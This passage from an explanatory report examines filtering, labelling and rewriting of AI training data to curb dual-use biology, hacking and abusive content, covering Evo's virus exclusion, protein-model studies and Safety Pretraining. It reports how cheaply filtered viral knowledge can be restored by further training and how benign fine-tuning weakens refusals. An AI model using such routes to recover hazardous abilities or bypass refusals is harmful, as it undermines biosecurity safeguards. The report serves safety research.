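The experiments published so far suggest that filtering becomes more effective in larger models, although it might be weakened by their greater ability to work out things they were never told. Besides the results for token filtering and DETER, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports tests of GRAM at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio, stores each dual-use subject in a separate part of the model, which a developer can delete for the public and keep for trusted users. With four subjects, one GRAM training run gives 16 possible combinations, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

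GRAM matched filtering at every model size, and the effect of removing a subject grew as the models got larger. Anthropic has not used the method in Claude and measured only how well the models predicted text. It warns that some dual-use abilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them.

Results from a far larger model give some support to that warning. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training corpus and from the practice tasks it used later in training, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software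 flaws, the model scored 81.0%, which was below the 90.5% of a similar version without these measures but still better than its predecessor.

That reduction is modest, but hacking ability may be especially hard to filter out, because a model that can write and debug complex software already has many of the skills needed to find flaws in it. Biology may be easier to separate, since a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing any virology, but nobody has published a comparable figure for biology in a model of that size.

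### What EleutherAI released and who has adopted it

EleutherAI published the code for the study and 18 models, most with intermediate versions from training. Its *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face also includes the test questions and the datasets for both training phases. But EleutherAI labels both datasets "not filtered" and lists no filtered version of either, so a developer who wants DCLM without the flagged documents has to run the filter again.

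A maintainer who published a filtered version would face the same problem as LAION, since anyone could compare it with the public original to find what the filter had removed. This hardly matters when the removed papers are harmless proxies, but it could matter when they are dangerous. A biology filter's false positives would make the dangerous documents somewhat harder to identify, as harmless deletions did in LAION's case, but they would help little if only half of the removed documents were harmless.

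Deleting the documents from the only public copy would avoid this, but developers would then have to get the text elsewhere to use some of the newer methods. DETER needs the removed text as negative examples, and GRAM needs it to train the part of the model that is kept for trusted users.

No widely used public text corpus appears to have adopted a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The developers known to filter dual-use text do it privately, for their own models. OpenAI said in the documentation for an open-weight model released in August 2025 that it had filtered the training data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). EleutherAI pointed out that none of the companies reporting such filters had described their methods, how much they removed, or what difference it made. Moonshot has since published a figure for the effect, though for hacking rather than biology.

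Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, told Fortune that AI companies could easily do this kind of work, "and who knows if they do it". Outsiders cannot check a private filter for false positives the way Dodge and colleagues checked C4's word list, and smaller developers cannot reuse it. Biologists who build shared datasets of genetic sequences have gone further than the maintainers of text corpora by leaving out some viruses.

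## OpenGenome: leaving viral sequences out of biological data

OpenGenome is a public dataset of DNA that researchers at the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, compiled with Stanford University and others to train a model called Evo. It contains about 300 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters A, C, G and T that make up DNA. They come from more than 80,000 genomes of bacteria and similar microbes, and from millions of sequences of plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria carry) and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). The researchers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Nguyen, Poli and colleagues (2024) write in *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo* that they did this "for safety considerations".

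### What a DNA model learns

Evo learns much as a language model does, by predicting each nucleotide from the ones before it. Nobody tells it what a gene is for. But organisms with badly damaged genes tend to die out, so a model that predicts surviving genomes well will usually find a damaging mutation improbable. The score of a sequence *x* is

S(*x*) = Σ log P(*x*ⱼ | all earlier nucleotides)

and a mutation that lowers the score a lot is probably harmful to the organism.

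To find out whether such scores mean anything, researchers rank a set of mutations by the model's scores and again by laboratory measurements, then compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of mutations and *d* is the difference between a mutation's two ranks. If a model puts five mutations in the right order except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is 0.9. A model that is guessing scores around 0.

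Vaccine researchers could use such predictions to estimate which changes a viral protein can tolerate, but someone trying to make a virus more dangerous might want the same information. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse some questions, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models cannot recognize intent or refuse a request. A developer who wants to release one openly therefore has few safeguards besides filtering the training data.

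### Who decided and where they wrote it down

Removing viruses from a DNA dataset is simpler than removing virology from web text, because biologists have already classified most of the viruses. The OpenGenome team kept a viral sequence only if the source database had recorded its taxonomic group in bacteria or similar microbes at least twice. They also excluded 19 families and 12 orders by name, including coronaviruses and the geminiviruses that infect plants. Finally, they dropped viruses classified too vaguely to rule out a eukaryotic host, which probably removed some harmless phages.

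At first the exclusion made little difference to the model's abilities, since Evo had not trained on animals or plants and could not predict the effects of mutations in human proteins either. That changed with Evo 2 in February 2025. Its dataset, OpenGenome2, includes all of the first OpenGenome and has 8.8 trillion nucleotides, most of them from eukaryotes but still none from the viruses that infect them. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* introduced Evo 1.5, which also trained on the original dataset and has the same gap.

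The developers made the decision themselves, with advice. According to Arc Institute's *Evo*, Stanford professor Tina Hernandez-Boussard and two colleagues investigated the first model's ethics and safety. After that model's release, outside experts warned that people might misuse such open models. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers then worked with these experts on the exclusions and safety tests for Evo 2.

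Both papers state the exclusion, and the first lists the excluded families. Someone who only downloads the data could easily miss it. Six months after the first upload, the documentation file for Arc Institute's *opengenome2* was still 31 bytes long and gave only the licence. Someone has proposed a fuller page on Hugging Face, with a warning about the missing viruses. A separate copy on Hugging Face has detailed documentation, but it lists viruses among the dataset's contents and doesn't mention that any are missing. A virologist who found that copy could reasonably expect it to include influenza.

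### BioRiskEval: does the gap last?

The Evo 2 team checked that the exclusion had worked. The model predicted the DNA of eukaryotic viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in human viruses. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from such viruses, the results were effectively random. Arc Institute's public announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), said the scientists had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about these pathogens. Brixi and colleagues were more cautious and warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

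In October 2025, Wei, Che and colleagues tested this with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval, described in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on public viral sequences, which took about 29 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The model's average correlation on 16 sets of mutations in human viruses rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose makers had not filtered out viruses.

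The model recovered faster when the viruses were closely related. It soon learned to predict a species it had never trained on if it had trained on others in the same genus, but it had much more trouble with a different genus. Excluding a single dangerous species while leaving its close relatives in the data would therefore achieve little.

Wei and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical formula to Evo 2's internal activity and a small sample of laboratory results, without training the model further, and got a correlation of 0.159. They took this as a sign that the model had learned relevant information despite the filter, possibly more than its scores reflect. But the same method gave about 0.10 with Llama 3.1, a language model that had not been trained as a DNA model, so much of the signal may have little to do with what Evo 2 learned.

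The researchers concluded that developers should not rely on filtering alone, though they did not call it useless. They stressed that the correlations were modest and that their results did not show Evo 2 to be a real-world threat. Even ESM-2, the unfiltered model they used for comparison, was not good at this task.

### Protein models trained with and without viruses

BioRiskEval could not measure how much the exclusion had weakened Evo 2 because no unfiltered version exists. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own models from scratch. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models are trained on proteins rather than DNA and learn by filling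 in hidden parts of each sequence.

Some models were trained on a full public collection of proteins, and others on filtered versions of it. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them, which together made up 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

Filtering made the models' predictions worse for viral proteins and left them almost unchanged for other proteins. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation for viral mutations by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion, with no clear effect in smaller models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral mutations, but 99% as much on other mutations.

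The narrow filter did surprisingly well. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrow one but had only about 1.6 times as much effect on how well the model predicted viral sequences. A maintainer could get much of the benefit from the narrow filter while keeping plant viruses and phages. However, the broader filter's advantage grew with model size, and the researchers did not train a 3-billion-parameter model on the narrowly filtered data.

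The losses also varied widely between viral families. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the decline in predicting viral proteins. The unfiltered models had performed best on that family, so performance there could fall furthest. For some other families, the filter made hardly any difference to predictions about mutations.

Training the filtered models on the removed proteins restored almost everything they had lost. For the largest model, the computing cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, roughly in line with the number of parameters between the two largest sizes. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000 to restore, which many organisations could afford, though Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

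The researchers conclude that filtering can selectively suppress an ability but "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard". They recommend also controlling access to the models or to the data needed to train them further. They trained each model only once and tested how well it predicted viral proteins, which doesn't directly measure what a person could do with it.

### Is biology text harder to restore?

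As with text, larger protein models lose more from filtering, and their other abilities mostly survive. The results seem to differ in how long the effect lasts. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training, while the protein models caught up.

But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step run would cost only about $50 in computing. They describe this as enough to reverse the filter, which is a stronger claim than the *Deep Ignorance* results support. Still, their estimate shows that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* was cheap to test and might be cheap to overcome.

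The more important difference may be the supply of data. Someone restoring a language model's knowledge has to find and prepare suitable scientific text, which can be expensive. But most viral protein sequences are already in public databases, so a filter on a DNA or protein dataset removes material that remains freely available elsewhere.

### What virologists lose

Evo 2 is a poor tool for anyone developing a vaccine or tracking how a human virus is changing. OpenGenome leaves out all eukaryotic viruses, whether or not they are dangerous, so the exclusion also affects people who study crop diseases or viruses that infect only insects.

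These researchers can use an unfiltered model or train a filtered one further. The low cost of restoring a filtered model weakens the safeguard but helps vaccine laboratories. A laboratory still needs someone who knows how to do the training, and in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments the restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

Leaving out human viruses would make a model unsuitable for some purposes. Prime Intellect describes METAGENE-1, a model trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs of mixed genetic material, as useful for detecting pathogens and monitoring outbreaks. A model used for this must be able to recognise viruses that make people ill.

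The training data for *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, also included human viruses. The paper judges the biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans, which it argues limits their influence on the model. Maiwald and colleagues' narrowest filter casts some doubt on this reasoning, since removing 0.11% of the proteins had a measurable effect, though in a different kind of model. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* gives another defence, that its models analyse sequences instead of writing new ones. That probably lowers the risk, but predictions could also help someone choose among possible changes to a virus, which is why two of BioRiskEval's three tests concern prediction.

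### Grading data by hazard

If anyone can put back what a dataset leaves out, the obvious next step is to control the most hazardous data before it becomes public. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues for this. Hernandez-Boussard and Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on Evo 2.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and Berke, 2026) sets out five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. The levels sort types of data by how much they would be expected to help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, and each level has restrictions to match. The plan applies to newly created data. For example, a laboratory that measured how a set of mutations affects the spread of a virus would have to decide which level its results belonged to before releasing them,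 and might then share them only under conditions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares this to the way researchers handle sensitive health records.

Supporters say most biological data would stay open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which features an interview with Pannu, estimates that the levels would restrict about 1% of data. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and Berke say the researchers endorsed data controls in general, which their five levels are meant to help put into practice. The researchers may not agree on which data to restrict.

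Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also supports managed access to high-risk data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for biological AI models, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools. The two would complement each other, since restricting new data would not limit access to capable models that are already available, and people could still train new ones if only existing models were controlled.

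Maiwald and colleagues found some support for data controls. When they removed only some viral families, the models became worse mainly at those families, and learning from the other families did not make up the loss. So restricting the data on one family could weaken models on that family without affecting much else. The results do not show that restricting new data would be enough, because the team restored its models' performance with sequences that were already public. Maiwald also coauthored the data-level proposal, which is relevant to his team's conclusion but does not change the measurements.

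The most serious worry is that access controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. In January 2020, scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccine developers began work within days. If they had needed to apply for access, even a two-week wait would have mattered. A system of levels would need a way to release data quickly during an outbreak, when experts may know least about how dangerous the data is.

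The political timing is also awkward because, according to Axios, the White House wants AI development to move fast and its Genesis Mission aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets.

### Newer biology datasets

Not all makers of other open biology datasets have followed OpenGenome. *TheBioCollection* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 52.6 billion tokens that turns public databases of molecules, proteins, genes and cells into text for language models. Training on it, along with scientific papers and web text, raised a model's average score on the team's biology tests from 0.223 to 0.499. The researchers removed malformed records, duplicates and anything that overlapped with their tests, but none of these cleaning steps was for safety.

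OpenVirus, by contrast, deliberately includes the viral sequences that OpenGenome excludes. The *Dataset Card for LucaVirus-OpenVirus-Gene* describes 10.4 million sequences, all from viruses, collected to train a model that specialises in them.

TheBioCollection keeps the original database identifier for every record. A developer who wanted to leave out proteins from human viruses could use those identifiers to look up where each protein came from, rather than guessing from the text.

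## Labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

The identifiers in TheBioCollection let one developer leave out human viruses while another keeps them. Some maintainers of text corpora deliberately offer this choice by publishing nearly everything with labels. Others have a language model rewrite harmful passages, which keeps the subject in the corpus but removes the abuse.

### RedPajama-V2: raw text with 46 measurements

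RedPajama-V2 contains 113 billion web documents in five European languages, taken from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RedPajama* that they removed very little because they did not want to prescribe what a good dataset is. Instead, they computed 46 "quality signals", such as a page's length, how repetitive it is, and how closely it resembles Wikipedia. A developer can combine these signals to reproduce earlier filters, including C4's.

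Only two of the signals concern harm. One counts how many words on a page appear in C4's obscenity list, and the other flags sites on the address blocklist that RefinedWeb used. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that both focus on sexual or otherwise "NSFW" material, and that they did not analyse personal information in the dataset.

Even so, a count is more flexible than C4's rule of deleting a page for any match. With the count and the page's length, a developer can set a limit on the share of listed words. Here is how three rules would treat some invented pages:

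| Page | Words | Listed words | Delete for any match | Delete for more than 10 | Delete if over 1% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive post | 200 | 6 | Deleted | Kept | Deleted |
| Explicit story | 5,000 | 150 | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Novel | 50,000 | 5 | Deleted | Kept | Kept |

The last rule gives the most sensible results here, though it still can't distinguish a slur from a quotation of one.

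The signals cover only about 50 trillion of the dataset's 124 trillion tokens, apparently the part that reads most like Wikipedia. The rest probably contains much of the worst text, and a developer has to measure it before using it.

Weber and colleagues tested the signals by training small models on differently filtered versions of the dataset. They write that filtering can lead to "wildly different" performance, but average scores for the smaller models ranged only from 35.3% to 37.6%. They did not test whether any combination of signals made a model less toxic.

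Labels can also describe licences. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) released a collection of Creative Commons web pages without removing duplicates, so that others could apply their own filters. Users can also discard doubtful cases, such as pages where the licence covers only one picture.

### Essential-Web: a library catalogue for web pages

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 23.6 billion English documents, each of which the company Essential AI labelled in 12 categories. These include the subject (using a numbering system like a library's), the type of page, the education a reader would need, and how technically correct the text is. A small language model assigned the labels, which took about 90,000 hours of processor time. Anyone who downloads the dataset can use the labels without repeating that work.

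To collect medical text, for example, Essential AI wrote a filter that keeps a page if it meets four conditions:

1. Its two subject labels are medicine and a science, which can be medicine again.
2. It is an academic or reference page, and not an advertisement, news story or personal blog.
3. It contains at least basic reasoning.
4. It is "highly" or "exceptionally" correct.

This filter kept 235 million documents, or 1% of the dataset. Adding DCLM's quality classifier left 81 million. A model that finished its training on these averaged 40.4% on five medical tests, compared with 37.2% for one that finished on DCLM-Baseline.

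A developer worried about dual-use biology could reverse the idea and delete pages about microbiology that are both academic and written for experts. This would remove many research papers while keeping pages written for the general public. Essential AI tested its labels only for gathering subjects, though, and they are less reliable at the level of detail such a filter would need. The company measured reliability by how often its labels matched those of two larger language models, using a variant of Cohen's kappa:

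κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the share of pages on which two labellers agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of pages and chance alone would give 70%, κ is 0.67. For broad subjects such as science, κ was 0.88, but for narrow ones such as algebra it was 0.63.

The only label for harmful content in *Essential-Web v1.0* is a page type called "Adult / Pornographic". No label covers hate, self-harm or personal data. A developer who wants to remove abusive text from the dataset would have to build a classifier or use an existing one, as with an unlabelled dataset.

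Before labelling anything, Essential AI applied quality rules that removed about a third of the English pages left after deduplication. One rule rejected pages with more than ten words from C4's list, unless they appeared to contain mathematics or code. Developers can apply a stricter limit, but they would have to go back to an earlier source to loosen it.

### When a label becomes an index

A label that helps one developer avoid a subject can help someone else find it. Essential AI measured this, though for mathematics and with the aim of finding pages. In a sample of 102.6 million documents, the mathematics label picked out 0.52% of the pages, and these included 97.6% of the pages from 42 known mathematics sites. Compared with searching at random, the label therefore improved the odds of finding such a page by a factor of

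0.976 / 0.0052 ≈ 188

The known sites were probably easier to recognise than a page of algebra on a personal blog. But a label for hazardous virology that worked even half as well would save someone a lot of searching. Essential AI also publishes a trillion-token sample already sorted by subject.

The danger of labelling depends on the kind of content. Labelling abusive posts adds little risk, because abuse is easy to find and people rarely need a dataset to learn how to write it. Labelling dual-use biology text is riskier. EleutherAI hoped that anyone trying to restore the missing knowledge to its filtered models would struggle to collect suitable text, and public labels would make that text much easier to collect. Labels can't solve the problem of illegal images, because the images would still be in the dataset.

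Maintainers could publish summary statistics about harmful content without identifying the pages that contain it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "data safety report card" for every new dataset, showing the distribution of safety scores in a sample and the frequency of phrases linked to 14 kinds of harm. Developers could use the card to compare datasets before choosing one, but not to filter them, and nobody could use it to find the harmful pages.

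### Common Corpus: warnings for some texts, rewriting for others

Common Corpus is a collection of about 2 trillion tokens from the French company PleIAs. Like the Common Pile, it contains only public domain and openly licensed material, but it covers many languages. The paper *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the collection's public domain newspapers and books are at least 80 years old and that many do not meet modern ethical standards. Deleting them would be a significant loss because there is far less digitised historical text than web text.

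Arnett and colleagues therefore designed a system that deletes nothing outright. Their open classifier, Celadon, gives each passage a grade from 0 to 3 for five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence. The total determines what happens next:

| Grades | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 3 or less, with no single grade of 3 | Left unchanged |
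| Total of 4 to 6, or a single grade of 3 and nothing else | Llama 3.1 writes a content warning |
| Total of 7 or more | Llama 3.1 rewrites the passage |

They set the thresholds high to preserve as much history as possible. A grade of 3, the highest, means that a text openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. But because the grades are added up, a passage with a 3 for race and a 3 for violence scores 6 and gets only a warning. A text needs points in at least three of the five categories to reach 7. A rule that also considered the highest single grade would catch extremely racist texts that score low in the other categories, which are presumably what most people would want rewritten first.

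The warnings explain why a passage might be harmful, in the passage's own language. Arnett and colleagues don't give Llama the classifier's grades, so it can write that a text is not toxic even when the classifier graded it as toxic. Developers who train on the corpus get both the old text and an explanation of what is wrong with it.

Celadon took 5 minutes to grade 100,000 passages on one processor, while Llama took 205. Celadon's accuracy is harder to judge. For disability, it gave the right grade 98.5% of the time, but about 98% of the passages in its training data had a grade of 0, so a program that always answered 0 would do nearly as well. On a measure that corrects for this, Celadon scored between 70% and 75% in the five categories. The "right" grades were themselves produced by Llama, which Arnett and colleagues had checked against very few human judgements.

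They did not train a model to test whether the warnings and rewriting help. Langlais and colleagues later trained two small models on Common Corpus. These did about as well as other models of their size on tests of grammar, stories and everyday reasoning, but those tests do not measure toxicity. Their account of the corpus briefly describes the toxicity system as a filter and gives no figure for how much text Llama rewrote.

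### Safety Pretraining: does rewriting make a model safer?

Maini and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, did train models to find out. They gave web pages a safety score from 0, the safest, to 5, and treated them according to the score:

1. Llama 3.1 rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in forms such as podcasts and classroom lessons, adding context about why the subject is sensitive.
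2. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses.
3. Llama turned those conversations into short moral lessons, written like educational web pages.
4. In a further version, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text, covering about 5% of its length, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm.

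They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then taught them all to refuse harmful requests. At that point nearly every attack failed, whatever the training data. The researchers next trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but can weaken refusals. This table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests:

| Training data | Successful attacks |
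|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus markers | about 8% |

The second row is the most surprising, because removing everything unsafe made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think the model had not learned how to respond to harmful text because it had never seen any. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model trained on some 4chan posts was easier to correct. But the filter was extremely strict and dropped any page that scored 1 or higher. The experiment did not test deleting only the worst pages, which a maintainer would be more likely to do.

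Rewriting alone lowered the rate to about five points below the unfiltered model's. Maini and colleagues write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but by their own figures the refusals helped more (8.5 points against 5.1), and the markers helped most of all. The markers are labels placed inside the text, and they work only if the harmful text stays in the training data. When the researchers introduced them after pretraining, the rate was about 30%. This is a good argument for putting safety labels in shared datasets, where developers can use them from the start.

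The markers are also useful while a model is writing. For each possible continuation, a program can estimate how likely the marker is to come next, then drop the half with the highest estimates. Someone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model could switch this filter off.

General test scores barely changed. The effect on harmless requests that sound harmful is less clear, because the paper reports a modest increase in unnecessary refusals in its introduction but no apparent cost in its results section. These results all come from small models, and the attacks tested whether a model would comply, not whether it contained dangerous knowledge.

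### What gets lost in rewriting

In one example from Maini and colleagues, the original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that the victims were Black and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of "people hanging from trees", and the parent explains that some people used to do very hurtful things to those who were different from them.

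The paper's excerpt of the conversation leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenir trade. It also adds the trees, which the caption doesn't mention. The mob in Duluth hanged its victims from a light pole. A model trained on the new version would learn that lynching was wrong, but it would learn less about what happened, and one detail would be false. With 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, nobody can check more than a tiny fraction for such mistakes.

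Rewriting can also distort the historical record. Arnett and colleagues ask Llama to stay close to the original style and wording, but they found that when a passage contains only a toxic belief, Llama rewrites it to argue the opposite. A racist editorial from 1890 could then become an anti-racist one. Langlais and colleagues hope that researchers will use the dates in Common Corpus to train models of a particular period, but a model trained on such rewritten text would underrepresent the racism that newspapers printed.

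The choice of model also affects which passages get rewritten. Before settling on Llama, Arnett and colleagues tried two other models as graders. Claude 3 Haiku gave the top grade more often than people did and sometimes refused to grade a passage, while GPT-3.5 tended to underestimate toxicity. Both projects chose Llama 3.1, so its classification of text as offensive now affects developers who may never have used it. A maintainer can limit this by publishing the original beside each rewritten passage, though the abusive text then stays in circulation.

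Rewriting is also a poor answer to dual-use knowledge, because a good rewrite preserves the facts. Many developers already rewrite web pages for reasons unrelated to safety. *Nemotron-CC*, by Su, Kong and colleagues, presents a dataset in which 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic, and gives a larger dataset and better test scores as its benefits. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes turning programming pages into textbooks, blogs and lecture notes, taking care to preserve commands and the meaning of the code. A textbook version of a page on breaking into a server would presumably explain the method more clearly than the original.

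Personal data is easier to rewrite because the exact details seldom matter. Dolma replaced phone numbers and email addresses with markers. Langlais and colleagues replace them with realistic invented ones, so that models still learn what such details look like. Their detector finds about 85% of the texts that contain phone numbers. The owners of the missed numbers have some protection, because readers can't easily tell which numbers are real. But an auditor can't tell either, and an invented number may belong to a real person.

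## Filtering once upstream or separately by each developer

When a maintainer deletes or rewrites text in a shared dataset, the decision applies to everyone who uses it, whereas labels let each developer decide what to filter. LAION cleaned its dataset once for all users, while the Swiss team behind Apertus filtered several shared datasets again for its own model. No published experiment appears to have compared the two arrangements, for instance by training some models on one filtered corpus and others on copies filtered by separate teams, so the comparison has to rest on individual cases and some arithmetic.

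### Cost, coverage and expert help

Computing is the easiest cost to compare. O'Brien and colleagues ran their biology filter on 80 processors for about 36 hours, or about 2,880 processor-hours. If 100 developers each repeated that run, they would use about 288,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, one shared run would cost about $8,640 and 100 separate runs about $864,000. Paying for its own run would not burden any single developer, since training a model costs far more.

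Expert work costs more. The biology filter depended on a collection of papers and test questions that had cost over $200,000 to compile, so 100 developers who each commissioned their own at that price would spend over $20 million. But developers can avoid most of this duplicate spending without sharing a filtered dataset, because they can share a blocklist, a set of labelled examples or a trained classifier and still filter separately.

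An upstream filter also protects against developers who would otherwise filter little. It is hard to know how many there are, because developers report so little about their filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal details from the training data, but its section on this filtering gives no thresholds or amounts. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

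An upstream filter covers only the dataset its maintainer controls. Nearly a quarter of the training mix in *Olmo 3* came from sources other than Common Crawl pages. Developers who add books, scientific papers or their own crawls have to filter those themselves.

The strongest reason to filter upstream is that few organisations can get lists of known illegal images. Even with access, LAION needed several attempts. The Internet Watch Foundation's first list, with 1.5 million hashes, matched 11 entries, and its broader selection a month later brought the total to 18. If 100 developers each needed such help, child-protection organisations would have to repeat these exchanges with all of them.

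Outsiders also find it easier to deal with one maintainer. During the same repair, Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every match. Without a single maintainer, Human Rights Watch would have had to find and persuade each developer separately.

### Corrections and fit to purpose

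Suppose someone asks ten developers to delete her home address, and each independently has an 80% chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If she instead asks one equally reliable maintainer, she has an 80% chance of keeping the address out of every later download. Old copies would still contain it, though, and a new version can take years, as it did for The Stack, where the wait was three years. A developer that filters its own data can correct a mistake before its next training run without waiting for the maintainer.

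A mistake in a shared filter affects more models, but outsiders are more likely to find it, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4's word list.

Separate filtering has a clear advantage when developers want different things. Rathi and Radford tried removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens to make models worse at medicine, and each setting gave a different balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping knowledge of biology. A company building a biology tutor would reasonably choose a different setting from one building a shopping assistant.

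The best filter also depends on what other safeguards a developer has. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. A larger share made the model noticeably more likely to produce nudity and sexual content, but had no consistent effect on hateful or self-harm images. A developer might therefore filter nudity strictly and rely on other safeguards against hateful images.

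### Ten models and one document

In a hypothetical example, ten developers each train one model. Every filter misses 5% of harmful documents and wrongly removes 5% of harmless ones. The developers either use the same filtered dataset or apply ten filters whose mistakes are independent.

| What happens to a given document | One shared filter | Ten independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful document reaches at least one model | 5% | 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% |
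| A harmful document reaches all ten models | 5% | Almost never |
| Average number of models a harmful document reaches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A harmless document is lost to all ten models | 5% | Almost never |

Shared filtering suits harms that a single model can cause. If one of ten open-weight models has learned a dangerous laboratory method, anyone can download that model, so keeping the method out of the other nine makes little difference. Separate filtering is better for knowledge that only one model needs to preserve. If the only page about a village's history is missing from the training data of nine models, a historian may still be able to get the information from the tenth.

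The third row matters for harms that grow with every copy, such as the spread of someone's address. On these assumptions, the address ends up in an average of 0.5 models under either arrangement. The person might still prefer one arrangement, depending on whether they would rather accept a smaller chance of their address appearing in all ten models or a larger chance of it appearing in at least one.

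### When one document is not enough

The 40% figure overstates the danger if a model has to learn from many harmful documents before it becomes dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 such documents. With a shared filter, all ten models train on the same 50. With independent filters, about 400 documents reach at least one model, but each model still gets about 50, and the one with the most gets about 60.

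Friedrich and colleagues found that the proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. They put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of about 8 million and another of 1 million. The model trained on the larger collection produced unsafe images for 20.6% of test prompts, most of which were designed to provoke them, and the model trained on the smaller one did so for 26.2%. A model trained without those pictures did so for 16.6%. If text works similarly, ten developers using separate but equally good filters would be protected about as well as if they shared one.

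Real developers are not equally careful, though, which restores much of the case for filtering upstream. If nine of ten developers each miss 5% of the 1,000 harmful documents and the tenth misses half, the tenth developer's model trains on 500 of them.

Ordinary filtering does nothing to stop a model from learning from the harmful documents it misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a training method called SGTM, which tries to confine what a model learns about a subject to parameters the developer can later delete. In one test, the filter had missed 144 million tokens on the subject. After the deletion, the model knew about as much about it as one trained normally on 965,000 such tokens, less than 1% of the number missed. The models were small, but the result suggests that developers can use their own training to reduce the effect of harmful content that a maintainer missed.

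The benefit of separate filters for harmless text is also limited. C4's word list removed 42% of documents in African American English. If ten developers used different filters that each removed 42% of these documents, hardly any would be missing from all ten models' training data, but every model would still lose 42% of them. Speakers of the dialect would gain little from the models losing different documents. Separate filtering would help them only if at least one developer used a filter that removed less of the dialect.

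### Developers who copy each other's filters

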